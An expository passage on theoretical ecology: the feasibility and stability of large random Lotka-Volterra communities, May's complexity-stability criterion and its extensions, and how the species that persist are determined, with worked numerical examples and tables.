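In his argument about large random communities, May drew the community matrix at random without checking whether any set of positive populations could produce it. In *The feasibility of equilibria in large ecosystems*, Dougoud, Vinckenbosch and colleagues (2018) describe feasibility, the requirement that all populations be positive at equilibrium, as a neglected concept in the debate. They credit Roberts, though, with pointing out the gap soon after May's work. In Roberts's simulations, the systems with a feasible equilibrium became more stable as species were added. Logofet later found that feasible equilibria become rare in competitive communities with many species.

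Dougoud and colleagues drew the interactions at random and chose the growth rates most favourable to feasibility. They first weakened the interactions as species were added, just fast enough to keep the community at a fixed distance from May's limit, so that a community satisfying his criterion at one size would satisfy it at every size. Even so, the probability that all species had positive equilibrium abundances went to zero as the number of species grew. This held for competition, mutualism and predation, and for three models that imitate the structure of real food webs.

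The equilibrium populations in the unstructured random communities behave like independent draws from a bell curve whose width stays the same as species are added, so each population has a fixed chance of being negative. If that chance is 1 per cent, all populations are positive in 37 per cent of communities of 100 species, but in only about 0.004 per cent of communities of 1,000.

If interactions weaken faster than this, the random differences average out. All the species can then be present at once only if each growth rate exceeds a certain fraction of the average, much as each carrying capacity had to for equal competitors. Food webs are a partial exception, because in two of the models the populations still varied from one random matrix to another when interactions were weak. The variation was greatest for top predators and least for species at the bottom of the web.

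These results don't contradict May's mathematics. Dougoud and colleagues show that his criterion still holds for Lotka–Volterra communities with a feasible equilibrium. But large communities with interactions of the strength he considered usually have no feasible equilibrium.

### How weak random competition must be

Bizeul and Najim (2019), in *Positive solutions for large random linear systems*, found how weak the interactions must be for all species to persist. They gave every species K = 1 and drew each interaction coefficient independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. As the number of species S grows, the probability that all of them coexist goes to 1 if σ√S stays below 1/√(2 ln S) by a fixed proportion, and to 0 if it stays above by a fixed proportion.

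| Species | σ√S must be below about | σ must be below about |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.033 |
| 1,000 | 0.27 | 0.0085 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 0.0023 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.19 | 0.00019 |

For 100 species, May's stability condition allows σ up to 0.1, three times as much. The middle column falls so slowly that, as Bizeul and Najim remark, one could easily mistake it for a constant.

A rough calculation explains the formula. If the interactions are weak, every rival has a population of about 1, so the load of all the rivals on species i is about the sum of the coefficients in its row. The sum of that many independent draws has a standard deviation of about σ√S. Therefore

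Nᵢ ≈ 1 − σ√S × Zᵢ

where Zᵢ is a draw from the standard normal distribution. A typical species has a Z near 0 and is in no danger. But coexistence requires all S species to be positive, and the largest of S such draws is roughly √(2 ln S), which is about 3.0 for 100 species and 3.7 for 1,000. Full coexistence therefore depends on the unluckiest species, the one whose rivals all happen to be harder on it than average. Adding species hurts in two ways. Each row has more coefficients to add up, and there are more rows, so the worst of them is likely to be worse. Most of the proof consists of showing that the terms this calculation leaves out, such as the effects of rivals on one another, are too small to matter.

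In a community of realistic size the threshold is a gradual slope. Bizeul and Najim simulated 500 random matrices at each setting, with 500, 2,000 and 5,000 species. Almost none were feasible when σ was 1.4 times the threshold or more, and almost all were when it was 0.7 times the threshold or less. At the threshold itself, their approximate formula gives about an 81 per cent chance for 100 species. Treating the populations as independent normal draws gives a similar picture for 100 species at other values of σ:

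| σ | Chance that all 100 species are positive |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | over 99% |
| 0.03 | 93% |
| 0.04 | 33% |
| 0.05 | 1% |

At σ = 0.05, half of May's limit, an average of about four of the 100 species have negative values. Jacquod (2026), in *Fixed-Point Abundances and the Onset of Extinctions in Multispecies Lotka-Volterra Ecosystems*, describes a general consensus that a community loses feasibility before stability as interaction strength rises. The first extinctions come from the lower tail of the distribution of populations, while the average is still well above zero. He argues that if only a few species have negative values, one can treat them as extinct and the solution remains a good approximation for the rest. If more species are lost, finding the survivors requires a separate calculation.

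A zero mean is an odd assumption for competitors because it makes half the interactions helpful. Akjouj and colleagues report that the threshold is the same for any competitive mean, and also when reciprocal effects are correlated. Average competition lowers every population by the same factor, and the random part of the load shrinks by that factor too because it depends on the rivals' numbers.

The threshold is sharp only when all the carrying capacities are equal. When they differ, it becomes a band of values of σ between failure and success, and average competition can also eliminate species. Suppose 100 species have a mean competition coefficient of 0.02. By the condition for equal competitors, a species is lost if its carrying capacity is more than 33 per cent below the average, even if the coefficients don't vary. If carrying capacities have a standard deviation of 15 per cent, the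 lowest of the 100 will typically fall below that limit.

The theorem is about species assembled at random. A low chance of full coexistence means that a large random collection of species will usually lose some of its members before it settles. A real meadow has already lost the species that did not fit, so the low chance is only weak evidence against large communities in nature.

### Communities with few links

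Most species in a large community may never affect each other directly. Akjouj and Najim (2021), in *Feasibility of sparse large Lotka-Volterra ecosystems*, let each species respond to exactly d others, with d at least ln S. The condition becomes

σ < 1/√(2d ln S)

With 100 species and ten links each, σ can reach 0.10, compared with 0.033 when every species interacts with every other. With 15,000 species and ten links each, the limit is 0.07, nearly forty times higher than in the fully connected case. The number of links replaces S in the part of the formula that measures the size of a row's sum. The logarithm still contains S because the limit depends on the worst-affected of all S species, however few links each one has.

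Akjouj and Najim proved this for two kinds of network. In one, the number of links grows in proportion to the number of species. In the other, the species form blocks of d, and each block responds to just one block, which may be itself. They left other arrangements as an open problem.

Giving every species the same number of links also prevents species from being excluded because they happen to have more competitors. If 100 species each compete with ten others on average, all with a coefficient of 0.3, the average population is about K/4. A species with fourteen competitors then faces total competition of roughly 14 × 0.3 × K/4, or 1.05K. This exceeds K, so the species cannot persist, even though every coefficient is identical.

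## Checking that the equilibrium recovers from disturbance

Once the equations have a positive solution, the next step is to check whether the populations return to it after a disturbance. If the competition matrix is known, a computer can do this by finding the eigenvalues of the community matrix. If nobody has measured the coefficients, as in many large communities, the eigenvalues can't be calculated directly, but May realized in 1972 that the statistics of the coefficients are often enough to show where the eigenvalues lie.

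### May's argument

Write xᵢ for the deviation of species i from its equilibrium population Eᵢ. While the deviations are small, their products are negligible, and the model reduces to

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ mᵢⱼxⱼ, with mᵢⱼ = −(rᵢEᵢ/Kᵢ)αᵢⱼ

The numbers mᵢⱼ make up the community matrix. May began with this linear equation and did not ask which model had produced it.

He then assumed that each species, left to itself, returns to equilibrium at the same rate d, its self-regulation, so every diagonal entry is −d. He also assumed that every other entry is nonzero with probability C, and that the nonzero entries are drawn from a distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The entries are drawn once and then stay fixed.

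The community matrix is therefore a random matrix with d subtracted along the diagonal, which moves every eigenvalue to the left by d. We can roughly estimate the size of the random matrix's own eigenvalues by multiplying the matrix by a pattern of deviations whose squares add up to 1. Each element of the result is a sum of S terms and has a variance of Cσ². The squares of all S elements add up to about SCσ², so the multiplication stretches the pattern by a factor of about σ√(SC). A second multiplication stretches it by about the same factor again. Repeated multiplication stretches a pattern at a rate set by the largest eigenvalues, so their size must be about σ√(SC).

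The circular law makes this exact. As S grows, the eigenvalues of the random matrix spread evenly over a disc in the complex plane, centred on zero and with radius σ√(SC). The lecture notes *Stability of large ecological communities* show this for a matrix of 500 species, and get the same disc whether the entries come from a bell curve or a uniform distribution. Only the mean and the variance matter. Self-regulation moves the centre of the disc to −d, so the whole disc lies to the left of zero if

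σ√(SC) < d

Suppose C = 0.2, σ = 0.2 and d = 1 per year. With 100 species, the radius is 0.2 × √20 = 0.89, and the equilibrium is stable. The rightmost eigenvalue is near −0.11, so the slowest-decaying disturbance takes about 6.6 years to halve, compared with 0.7 years for a species on its own. With 150 species, the radius is 1.10 and the equilibrium is unstable, with some disturbances doubling about every seven years. The limit for stability is 125 species, and halving σ raises it to 500.

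If every species has the same d, dividing the community matrix by −d gives the competition matrix. The criterion becomes σ√(SC) < 1, where σ is now the spread of the competition coefficients. For 100 species that all interact, the limit is σ = 0.1, the same value mentioned in the discussion of feasibility.

Large systems switch abruptly from stable to unstable, as Gardner and Ashby had suspected. May's formula came within 30 per cent of their computer results even for four variables. One of the two tentative lessons he drew for ecology was that a species with many partners should interact weakly with each, because σ and C affect stability through the product σ²C.

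May also concluded that model communities are more likely to be stable when their interactions come in blocks. He calculated from Gardner and Ashby's trials that communities of 12 species with 15 per cent connectance are essentially never stable. If the 12 species instead form three separate blocks of four, with 45 per cent connectance inside each block, 35 per cent of the communities are stable.

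But May's own formula doesn't explain why the community is stable more often when it is divided into blocks. SC is 1.8 for the whole community and for each block. With Gardner and Ashby's values (σ² = 1/3 and an average d of 0.55), σ√(SC) is 0.77 in both cases, which is over the limit of 0.55. The blocks do better because the change from stable to unstable is gradual when S is only four. Each block is stable about 70 per cent of the time despite being over the limit, so all three are stable about 35 per cent of the time (0.7 cubed). This advantage would disappear with blocks of 400 species, because the change would be much sharper.

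### Effects that come in pairs

May drew the effect of species i on species j independently of the effect of j on i. In most real interactions the two are related. Allesina and Tang (2011), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, extended the criterion to such cases using the elliptic law. When the two effects have a reciprocal correlation ρ, the disc becomes an ellipse that reaches σ√(SC)(1 + ρ) to either side of its centre and σ√(SC)(1 − ρ) above and below it. The criterion is then

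σ√(SC)(1 + ρ) < d

This happens because of feedback loops between pairs of species. If two species compete, a surplus of the first depresses the second, which lets the first grow further. If one species eats the other, a surplus of prey feeds more predators, which then cut the prey back. In the running example, the limit of 125 species falls to 56 when ρ = 0.5 and to 31 when ρ = 1, and rises to 500 when ρ = −0.5.

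Allesina and Tang drew every coefficient from a normal distribution and then arranged the signs. When each pair had opposite signs, as with predator and prey, ρ was −2/π, or about −0.64. When each pair had matching signs, half of them competitors and half mutualists, ρ was about +0.64. The coefficients have the same mean and spread in both cases as they do when the signs are random, but the communities become unstable at different sizes. With σ = 0.5, C = 0.1 and d = 1, stability fails at 40 species for random signs, 304 for predators and prey, and 15 for the mixture of competitors and mutualists.

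Two of Allesina and Tang's results contradicted common opinion among ecologists. In simulations with C = 0.33, σ = 0.1 and d = 0.25, predator–prey communities had at least a 50% chance of being stable with up to 148 species, compared with 125 or 75 when the links followed one of two standard models of food-web structure. Having mostly weak interactions also made predator–prey communities less stable, because it reduced the size of the average product of the paired effects. In both comparisons, every link had the same expected strength. Allesina and Tang point out that real generalists probably interact more weakly with each partner than specialists do, so the finding about structure holds only if strength and structure are unrelated.

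### Average competition and variation in competition

In the same simulations, communities made up only of competitors had at least an even chance of being stable with up to 12 species, compared with 26 for communities with random interaction signs. The case of equal competitors shows that competition itself is not destabilizing.

Suppose every pair has the same coefficient α and every species has the same r and K, so each population rests at E = K/(1 + (S − 1)α). There are only two kinds of disturbance to consider. If every population is too high by the same number, the excess shrinks at rate r, whatever S is. If some are too high and others too low, so that the deviations cancel out, the rivals of species i are together too low by exactly as much as species i is too high. The extra load on species i is then (1 − α) times its own deviation, which shrinks at the rate

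r(1 − α)/(1 + (S − 1)α)

This is positive for any number of species if α is below 1. So a thousand equal competitors are as stable as two, in the sense that they do return. They return slowly, though. With r = 0.5 per year and α = 0.5:

| Species | Years for an imbalance to halve |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 50 | 71 |
| 100 | 140 |

Now let the coefficients vary around their mean μ with spread σ. The competition matrix is then the equal matrix plus a random one, and for species that limit themselves equally the criterion is

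σ√S(1 + ρ) < 1 − μ

Mazzarisi and Smerlak (2024), in *Complexity-stability relationships in competitive disordered dynamical systems*, give the version with ρ = 0, in which the left-hand side contains only the variation. For 100 species, σ must then stay below 0.098 if the mean is 0.02, and below 0.05 if the mean is 0.5. Stronger average competition therefore lowers the limit on σ, but as long as it is below 1 it cannot destabilize the community without variation.

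The figure for competitors in the simulations is low because only a third of the pairs interacted. The effects in the other pairs are zero, and these zeros add to the variation when the mean is not zero. Because the zeros come in pairs, they also make the two effects within a pair correlated. With those settings, ρ is about 0.54.

A mean effect also adds one eigenvalue outside the ellipse, close to −(1 + (S − 1)μ) when d is 1. It belongs to the disturbance in which all species rise or fall together. For competitors, this eigenvalue lies far to the left of zero and does not threaten stability. For mutualists, μ is negative, and the eigenvalue can cross zero while the ellipse is still well to the left. If 100 species help each other with a mean coefficient of −0.012 and a spread of 0.05, the ellipse has a radius of only 0.5, but the total help each species gets from the other 99 is 1.19 times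 its self-limitation, so the single eigenvalue is positive. According to Baron (2026), in *Random matrix theory*, populations oscillate when the ellipse crosses zero and depart exponentially from equilibrium when the single eigenvalue does.

### What the criterion assumes

May's model gives every species about the same number of links. Baron reports a version for uneven networks, in which a community with uncorrelated effects and d = 1 is stable if

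pσ²(1 + s²) < 1

Here p is the average number of links per species, and s is the standard deviation of the number of links per species, divided by p. The running example with 100 species has p = 20 and pσ² = 0.8. If the number of links has a standard deviation of 10, s² is 0.25 and the left-hand side rises to 1.0, leaving no margin.

The criterion also requires many links per species and a distribution of interaction strengths that doesn't change as the community grows. May stated it more generally. In *The Stability of Large Random Matrices and Their Products* (1984), Cohen and Newman constructed counterexamples to his claim and to a later version by Hastings. They worked in a somewhat different setting, in which a new random matrix multiplies the deviations at each time step.

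May's formula can also fail in his own setting. If 100 species have d = 1 and only ten of the 9,900 possible effects are nonzero, each with a strength of 10, the radius σ√(SC) is 3.2, far over the limit of 1. But a disturbance can amplify itself only if the effects form a loop, and ten effects scattered at random among 100 species have less than a 1 per cent chance of forming one. Without loops, every eigenvalue is −1 and the community is stable. Mathematicians have since proved the circular law for coefficients drawn independently from one fixed distribution of finite variance, so the counterexamples limit where May's formula applies but do not overturn it.

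May's assumption that an equilibrium exists is a bigger gap, since most large random communities with interactions near his limit have no feasible equilibrium. A separate problem is that he assumed the same self-regulation, d, for every species. In a Lotka–Volterra community, d for species i is rᵢEᵢ/Kᵢ, and each row of the community matrix is multiplied by a different factor. Self-regulation and the effects of other species are therefore both weak for a rare species and strong for a common one. Critics of May argued that realistic abundances would give drastically different results.

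In a small community they can. Take three species with the following coefficients and r = 0.5 for each:

| | from species 1 | from species 2 | from species 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| on species 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| on species 2 | 0.05 | 1 | 2 |
| on species 3 | 1.35 | 0.05 | 1 |

With carrying capacities of 1,101, 915 and 720, the equilibrium has 300 of each species and is locally stable. With capacities of 701, 715 and 710, it has 300, 100 and 300, and small disturbances cause widening oscillations. The competition coefficients are the same in both cases.

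Gibbs, Grilli and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of population abundances on the stability of large random ecosystems*, found that cases where abundances change whether a community is stable disappear as communities get larger. They multiplied each row of a random interaction matrix by a random abundance. For uncorrelated reciprocal effects, they derived an equation for the edge of the region containing the eigenvalues. A community loses stability when this edge reaches zero. At that point, the squared abundances in the numerator and denominator cancel, so the community matrix is stable exactly when the interaction matrix is.

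They had no such formula for correlated effects, so they relied on simulation. For each setting, with up to about 300 species, they drew 15,000 stable interaction matrices together with abundances and counted how often the abundances made the equilibrium unstable. This proportion fell exponentially with the number of species. It also fell exponentially when they drew growth rates evenly from the feasibility domain and let the matrix determine the abundances, which is the fairer test because real abundances depend on the interactions. Abundances still affect how fast a community recovers, because a species at 1 per cent of its carrying capacity regulates itself at 1 per cent of its growth rate.

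Mazzarisi and Smerlak question the form of the equations instead. They study competitors that follow

dNᵢ/dt = Nᵢ^p − Nᵢ^q Σⱼ AᵢⱼNⱼ

where Aᵢⱼ is positive and the exponents p and q (unrelated to the p above) describe how growth and losses rise with a population's size. With p = q = 1 this is the Lotka–Volterra model. If p is greater than q, adding species destabilizes the community, as in May's result. If p is smaller than q, adding species makes it more stable. One of their reasons for taking the second case seriously is that the growth of an organism rises roughly as the ¾ power of its size, and entire communities seem to show a similar pattern that nobody has explained.

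Surprisingly, the paper's condition for identical species implies that two species cannot coexist stably but three or more can when p = 0.75, q = 1, and each individual harms members of other species twice as much as members of its own. In the Lotka–Volterra model, a competition coefficient of 2 rules out stable coexistence for any number of species.

The result depends on the exponents giving rare species an advantage. With p = 0.75 and q = 1, the growth rate per individual rises without limit as a population shrinks. With p = 1 and q = 1.5, the values Mazzarisi and Smerlak used for most of their simulations, rivals have almost no effect on a very rare species. This advantage resembles the self-limitation in Garvey and Fowler's model and also needs its own evidence. Mazzarisi and Smerlak also show that models behave as May described whenever the growth rate per individual depends only on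 a weighted sum of the populations, as it does in the model used here.

### Disturbances of any size

Eigenvalues don't determine what happens after a large disturbance, such as a drought that kills half of every population. To show that the populations recover, mathematicians look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity calculated from the populations that is lowest at the equilibrium and falls over time everywhere else. The populations must then return to the equilibrium, as a ball rolling in a bowl with friction settles at the bottom.

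MacArthur found one for species that share food. His model has dNᵢ/dt = Nᵢ(rᵢ − Σⱼ aᵢⱼNⱼ), with aᵢⱼ = aⱼᵢ. Consider

V = ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼNᵢNⱼ − Σᵢ rᵢNᵢ

The partial derivative of V with respect to Nᵢ is Σⱼ aᵢⱼNⱼ − rᵢ, which equals −gᵢ, where gᵢ is the per-capita growth rate of species i. Over time, V changes at the rate −Σᵢ Nᵢgᵢ², which is never positive. So V keeps falling as long as any population is changing.

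V could still have several low points. Two species with coefficients of 1.5 in both directions have two, one for each species alone, and the starting numbers determine which one the populations reach. This cannot happen when the coefficients come from diets, because the curvature of V in any direction u is then a sum over the plants of (Σᵢ c_iβ uᵢ)², each multiplied by a positive weight, which is never negative. The two grazers living on grass and shrubs therefore settle at 387 and 1,148 from any starting numbers, provided no plant disappears. Diets give symmetric coefficients, with ρ close to 1, which is the least stable value in Allesina and Tang's criterion. But that criterion assumes coefficients are independent from one pair of species to the next, whereas coefficients derived from food are linked across the whole community.

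In the 1970s the ecologist B. S. Goh used a function that doesn't need symmetry:

V = Σᵢ (Kᵢ/rᵢ)(Nᵢ − Eᵢ − Eᵢ ln(Nᵢ/Eᵢ))

Each term is zero when species i is at equilibrium and positive otherwise, and it grows without limit as the species approaches extinction. Write uᵢ for Nᵢ − Eᵢ, which may now be large. Since Σⱼ αᵢⱼEⱼ = Kᵢ, the growth rate per individual is −(rᵢ/Kᵢ) Σⱼ αᵢⱼuⱼ. The factors of r and K cancel, leaving

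dV/dt = −Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ

The equilibrium is globally stable if the double sum is positive for every possible set of deviations. Because uᵢuⱼ appears twice, once with αᵢⱼ and once with αⱼᵢ, only the average of the two coefficients matters. So the test is to replace each pair of coefficients with their average and check that all eigenvalues of the resulting matrix are positive.

For two species with coefficients of 0.5, the sum is u₁² + u₁u₂ + u₂², which is positive unless both populations are at equilibrium. With coefficients of 1.5, the sum is u₁² + 3u₁u₂ + u₂², which can be negative. If one species is ten individuals above equilibrium and the other ten below, it equals −100 and V rises. In the first example of this report, with populations of 500, 300 and 400, the averaged matrix has eigenvalues of about 0.43, 0.85 and 1.72. All three are positive, so that equilibrium is globally stable.

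A matrix that fails the test may still have a globally stable equilibrium, because some matrices that fail when V weights all species equally pass with other weights. Gibbs and colleagues note that nobody knows a simple test for whether suitable weights exist.

For random coefficients, averaging a pair reduces the spread from σ to σ√((1 + ρ)/2). The averaged matrix is symmetric, and the eigenvalues of a symmetric random matrix extend twice as far as the circular law would give for the same spread, a result known as the semicircle law. All the eigenvalues are therefore positive if

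σ√(2S(1 + ρ)) < 1

Weak average competition barely changes this, because it only adds one large positive eigenvalue and shifts the others slightly. When ρ = 0, this test for global stability requires σ to be about 30 per cent lower than local stability does, but the two conditions coincide when ρ = 1.

### Which threshold comes first

A community that satisfies neither condition could still have a feasible equilibrium, but its populations might oscillate around it or reach an outcome that depends on their starting abundances. Lechón-Alonso, Kundu and colleagues (2026) asked in *Robust coexistence in competitive ecological communities* how often this happens when many competitors interact at random.

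They assumed that every species can grow alone and that all species limit themselves equally strongly, though they report that relaxing the second assumption makes no difference. They drew each pair of interaction coefficients independently from a distribution with a competitive mean, a spread and a correlation between the two coefficients in a pair. Some coefficients may be negative, as long as each species harms the others on average. No species arrives from outside. They then raised self-limitation from zero and recorded the level at which the equilibrium became globally stable and the level above which it stayed feasible. Raising self-limitation is equivalent to lowering σ with self-limitation fixed at 1, as it is in the rest of this report.

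As before, average competition doesn't affect feasibility, but it makes all the populations smaller, which may put them at greater risk from chance events that the equations leave out.

In small communities, feasibility can appear and disappear several times as self-limitation rises, as Lechón-Alonso and colleagues show for one set of four species. In larger communities, it usually appears just once, and it does so after stability. The self-limitation needed for global stability grows in proportion to √S, where S is the number of species. The self-limitation needed for feasibility grows slightly faster, because the worst-placed of all S species must also survive, so the gap between the two widens as S increases.

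They also derived a formula for the probability that all species are present. For 100 species with weak average competition, it gives the second column of this table, and the two stability conditions give the others:

| ρ | σ with an even chance that all are present | Globally stable if σ is below | Locally stable if σ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.041 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 0 | 0.038 | 0.071 | 0.100 |
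| 0.5 | 0.035 | 0.058 | 0.067 |
| 1 | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

As interactions become more variable, a community of 100 loses species long before the equilibrium could become unstable. When ρ = 0 and σ is at the global stability limit of 0.071, the probability that all 100 species are present is about one in 24 million. A large random community with all its competitors present is therefore almost certain to recover from any disturbance that drives none of them extinct. This also rules out lasting cycles and chaos among all the species, because Lotka–Volterra populations can fluctuate indefinitely without extinctions only if a feasible equilibrium exists, and if that equilibrium is globally stable, they settle to it.

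May's limit therefore matters much less for competitors than its fame suggests. A random community could be feasible but unstable only at a σ where almost no communities are feasible. It makes sense to check feasibility first and, if the community is large and there is no reason to suspect a pattern in its coefficients, to expect a feasible equilibrium to be stable.

A large community can still have an unstable feasible equilibrium if its coefficients follow a pattern. Thirty copies of the three-species example with populations of 300, 100 and 300, with no links between the copies, make a community of 90 competitors whose feasible equilibrium is unstable. The theorem doesn't cover this community because its coefficients aren't independent draws. For a measured matrix, it is safer to calculate the eigenvalues than to rely on the community's size.

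Lechón-Alonso and colleagues also simulated communities that start with too many species to coexist. In one simulation, 50 competitors began with half the self-limitation required for feasibility, which was also too little for global stability. As species died out, both thresholds fell for the survivors, and the stability threshold stayed below the feasibility threshold. The community reached the stability threshold first, and from then on its final state no longer depended on the starting numbers. It lost a few more species, which could not reinvade, and settled at a globally stable equilibrium. The stability threshold also stayed below the feasibility threshold in repeated simulations with other random draws.

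This applies to communities that are isolated or that newcomers seldom reach. If a few immigrants of every species keep arriving, the community never loses the species that prevent it from settling. Lechón-Alonso and colleagues accept that such communities may keep fluctuating.

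## Finding which species remain when not all can

When a pool of species cannot all live together, many smaller groups could reach a feasible equilibrium, but most would not last because an absent species could invade. In a final community, every resident has a positive population at equilibrium and every absent species has a negative invasion growth rate, meaning the residents' load on it exceeds its carrying capacity. In the trio that can coexist only in pairs, species 1 and 2 meet both conditions, since both have positive populations and their combined load on species 3 is 1.09, which exceeds its capacity of 1.

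### A pool of three solved by hand

Take three competitors with carrying capacities of 1,000, 650 and 400. Species 1 competes with each of the others with a coefficient of 0.6 in both directions, while species 2 and 3 do not affect each other. There are eight groups to check:

| Residents | Populations at equilibrium | Absent species that can invade |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 2 |
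| 2 | 650 | 1 and 3 |
| 3 | 400 | 1 and 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 953 and 78 | none |
| 1 and 3 | 1,188 and −313 | (infeasible) |
| 2 and 3 | 650 and 400 | 1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1,321, −143 and −393 | (infeasible) |

Only species 1 and 2 together pass. Their load on species 3 is 0.6 × 953, or 572, well above its capacity of 400.

Treating every species with a negative population as extinct is a good approximation when interactions are weak and few values are negative, but here it would wrongly remove species 2 along with species 3. Species 1 would be left alone at 1,000, and species 2 could then invade, since its capacity of 650 exceeds the load of 600 on it. Species 2 came out negative because species 3's population of −393 raises species 1 to 1,321 in the equations, and the excess pushes species 2 below zero. It is safer to remove species one at a time and check whether any removed species can return.

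### Linear complementarity

Nobody can check every group in a pool of fifty. Fortunately, the two checks combine into a problem that mathematicians already know how to solve. Let wᵢ be the amount by which the load on species i exceeds its carrying capacity:

wᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼNⱼ − Kᵢ

A final community is a set of populations for which every species satisfies

Nᵢ ≥ 0, wᵢ ≥ 0 and Nᵢwᵢ = 0

The last condition requires at least one of the two numbers to be zero. A resident has w = 0 because its load equals its capacity, and an absent species has N = 0. Finding N and w that satisfy these conditions is a linear complementarity problem. For the pool of three species, the solution is N = (953, 78, 0) and w = (0, 0, 172).

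In the doctoral thesis *Assembling Large Ecological Communities* (2020), Marcelo Serván solves the problem with the Lemke–Howson algorithm from game theory. Each species becomes a strategy in a game, and one extra strategy stands for the environment. An absent species corresponds to a strategy that nobody plays because it would have a lower payoff than the ones in use. The algorithm starts from a trivial solution and repeatedly swaps one variable for another until all the conditions hold.

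His worked example has two species that help each other with strength 1 and limit themselves with strength 2. Alone, the first would decline at rate 1 and the second would grow at rate 3. Three exchanges give shares of 1/9 for the first species, 5/9 for the second and 3/9 for the environment. Dividing each species' share by the environment's gives populations of 1/3 and 5/3, so the first species survives with the second's help. In the worst case the number of exchanges doubles with each added species, but he reports that this never happens in practice.

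If the competition matrix is symmetric, the survivors are easier to find. MacArthur's function V, with αᵢⱼ in place of aᵢⱼ and Kᵢ in place of rᵢ, has slope wᵢ in the direction of Nᵢ. The end state is the lowest point of V over nonnegative populations, where the slope is zero for a resident and positive for an absent species. In the pool of three, V is −500,000 with species 1 alone and −501,953 with species 1 and 2. Any standard program for quadratic optimization can therefore find the survivors. Cui and colleagues treat this link between ecology and constrained optimization as one of the main themes of their lectures.

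### When there is only one end state

For two species with K = 1,000 and coefficients of 1.5 in both directions, the complementarity conditions have three solutions: species 1 alone, species 2 alone, and both at 400. The third satisfies them only because there is no absent species to test, and the earlier eigenvalue calculation showed that it is unstable. Each solution is therefore only a candidate until one checks that the resident species are stable with each other.

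The problem has exactly one solution for every choice of carrying capacities if and only if, for every group of species in the pool, the part of the competition matrix describing that group has a positive determinant. For two species, the condition is that α₁₂α₂₁ is below 1. Any matrix that meets the earlier condition for global stability, that all eigenvalues are positive after each αᵢⱼ is averaged with αⱼᵢ, also meets this one.

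Such matrices have a further advantage, which is that the populations reach the end state from any starting numbers, as long as every species is present at the start. Goh's function shows this after a small addition. For each species that will be absent, add a term (Kᵢ/rᵢ)Nᵢ. If uᵢ is again the deviation of species i from its final population, the function changes at the rate

dV/dt = −Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ − (Σ of Nᵢwᵢ over the absent species)

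where wᵢ is calculated at the end state. The test makes the first sum positive, and the second is positive because every absent species faces a load above its capacity. So V keeps falling until the losers are gone and the residents are at equilibrium.

A unique end state can be unstable. For example, the three species with an equilibrium of 300, 100 and 300 satisfy the determinant condition, so no other group of them passes the two checks, but their equilibrium is unstable. As coefficients vary more widely from pair to pair, a large pool eventually no longer has a unique end state.

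### All together or one at a time

So far, every species has been present from the start. That suits a laboratory experiment that begins with a soil sample in a flask, but species reach an island or a new pond one after another. Marcelo Serván compares the two procedures, assuming that newcomers arrive in small numbers and rarely enough for the residents to settle between arrivals.

If the matrix is symmetric, or can be made symmetric by multiplying its rows and columns by positive constants, both procedures have the same possible end states. This is because every successful invasion raises the sum of KᵢNᵢ over the residents, so assembly cannot return to an earlier community. In the pool of three, the sum is 160,000 for species 3 alone, 582,500 once species 2 joins it, and 1,003,906 after species 1 drives out species 3. When all the carrying capacities are equal, the sum is proportional to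 the total number of individuals.

The order in which species arrive can still affect which ones remain if the symmetric matrix has a negative eigenvalue. In one pool of five species, one order of arrival leaves species 1, 2 and 4, and another leaves species 1, 3 and 5. Starting with all five at low density leaves species 1, 3 and 4.

Without symmetry, the two procedures can disagree even when the end state is unique. Suppose species 2 beats species 1, species 3 beats species 2, and species 1 beats species 3. Each has K = 1,000 and r = 0.5 per year. The winner of each pair affects the loser with a coefficient of 1.3, and the loser affects the winner with 0.4. No two of them can coexist. But the two coefficients in each pair average 0.85, which passes the test for global stability, so all three together settle at 370 each from any starting numbers.

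If the three species arrive centuries apart, species 2 replaces species 1, species 3 replaces species 2, and species 1 then returns and replaces species 3, so the habitat never holds more than one species for long. All three coexist only if species 3 arrives while species 1 is still declining, within roughly seventy years after the first individual of species 2 arrives.

*Emergent coexistence and the limits of reductionism in ecological communities* reports that stable communities formed from random pools of species commonly contain at least one pair that could not coexist without the others. Growing species in pairs is therefore a poor way to find out which could belong to the same community.

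Early work on arrival order used simulations. In 1983, W. M. Post and Stuart Pimm added species one at a time to Lotka–Volterra food webs and found that the webs became harder to invade as assembly went on. In 1996, Richard Law and R. Daniel Morton counted a group of species as coexisting if it was permanent, meaning that no population drifted towards zero, whether or not the group settled at an equilibrium. The same pool of species could produce different communities depending on the order of arrival. Some of the final communities, which ecologists call Humpty-Dumpty communities, could not be rebuilt from their own members because assembly had depended on species that later disappeared. Reintroducing exactly the species that used to live in a place might therefore not restore the old community.

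Marcelo Serván tested a million random species pools at each setting, all with strong self-limitation, for cases in which no order of arrival works. In one example with seven species, adding species 7, 6, 5, 3 and 2 produces a community of five, but adding either of the remaining two then drives out a resident, and every other order also fails. The proportion of such cases dropped quickly as the number of species grew, which suggests that they are mostly a problem of small communities, at least when self-limitation is strong enough to make the end state unique.

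The assumption that arrivals are rare matters too. *Invasion and Interaction Determine Population Composition in an Open Evolving System* (Park, Shimada and colleagues, 2022) used a modified model that capped the total population and linked each newcomer to five randomly chosen residents. When arrivals were slow and interactions strong, a few species dominated until others abruptly replaced them. When arrivals were fast, many species were present in similar numbers, because newcomers kept diluting the residents before any of them could take over. Most of that diversity would vanish if the arrivals stopped.

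### How many remain

In 2018, Serván and four colleagues calculated the exact probability that any given group of species survives from one kind of random pool. In this pool, growth rates and interactions are equally likely to be positive or negative, and self-limitation is strong enough for a unique end state. Because of this symmetry, every pattern of signs in the solution is equally likely. For a group of k species from a pool of n, the chance that all k have positive populations is 1 in 2 to the power k, and the chance that none of the others can then invade is 1 in 2 to the power n − k. The product is 1 in 2 to the power n for every group, so the number of survivors has the same distribution as the number of heads in n tosses of a fair coin. From a pool of 100, between 40 and 60 species survive about 96 per cent of the time.

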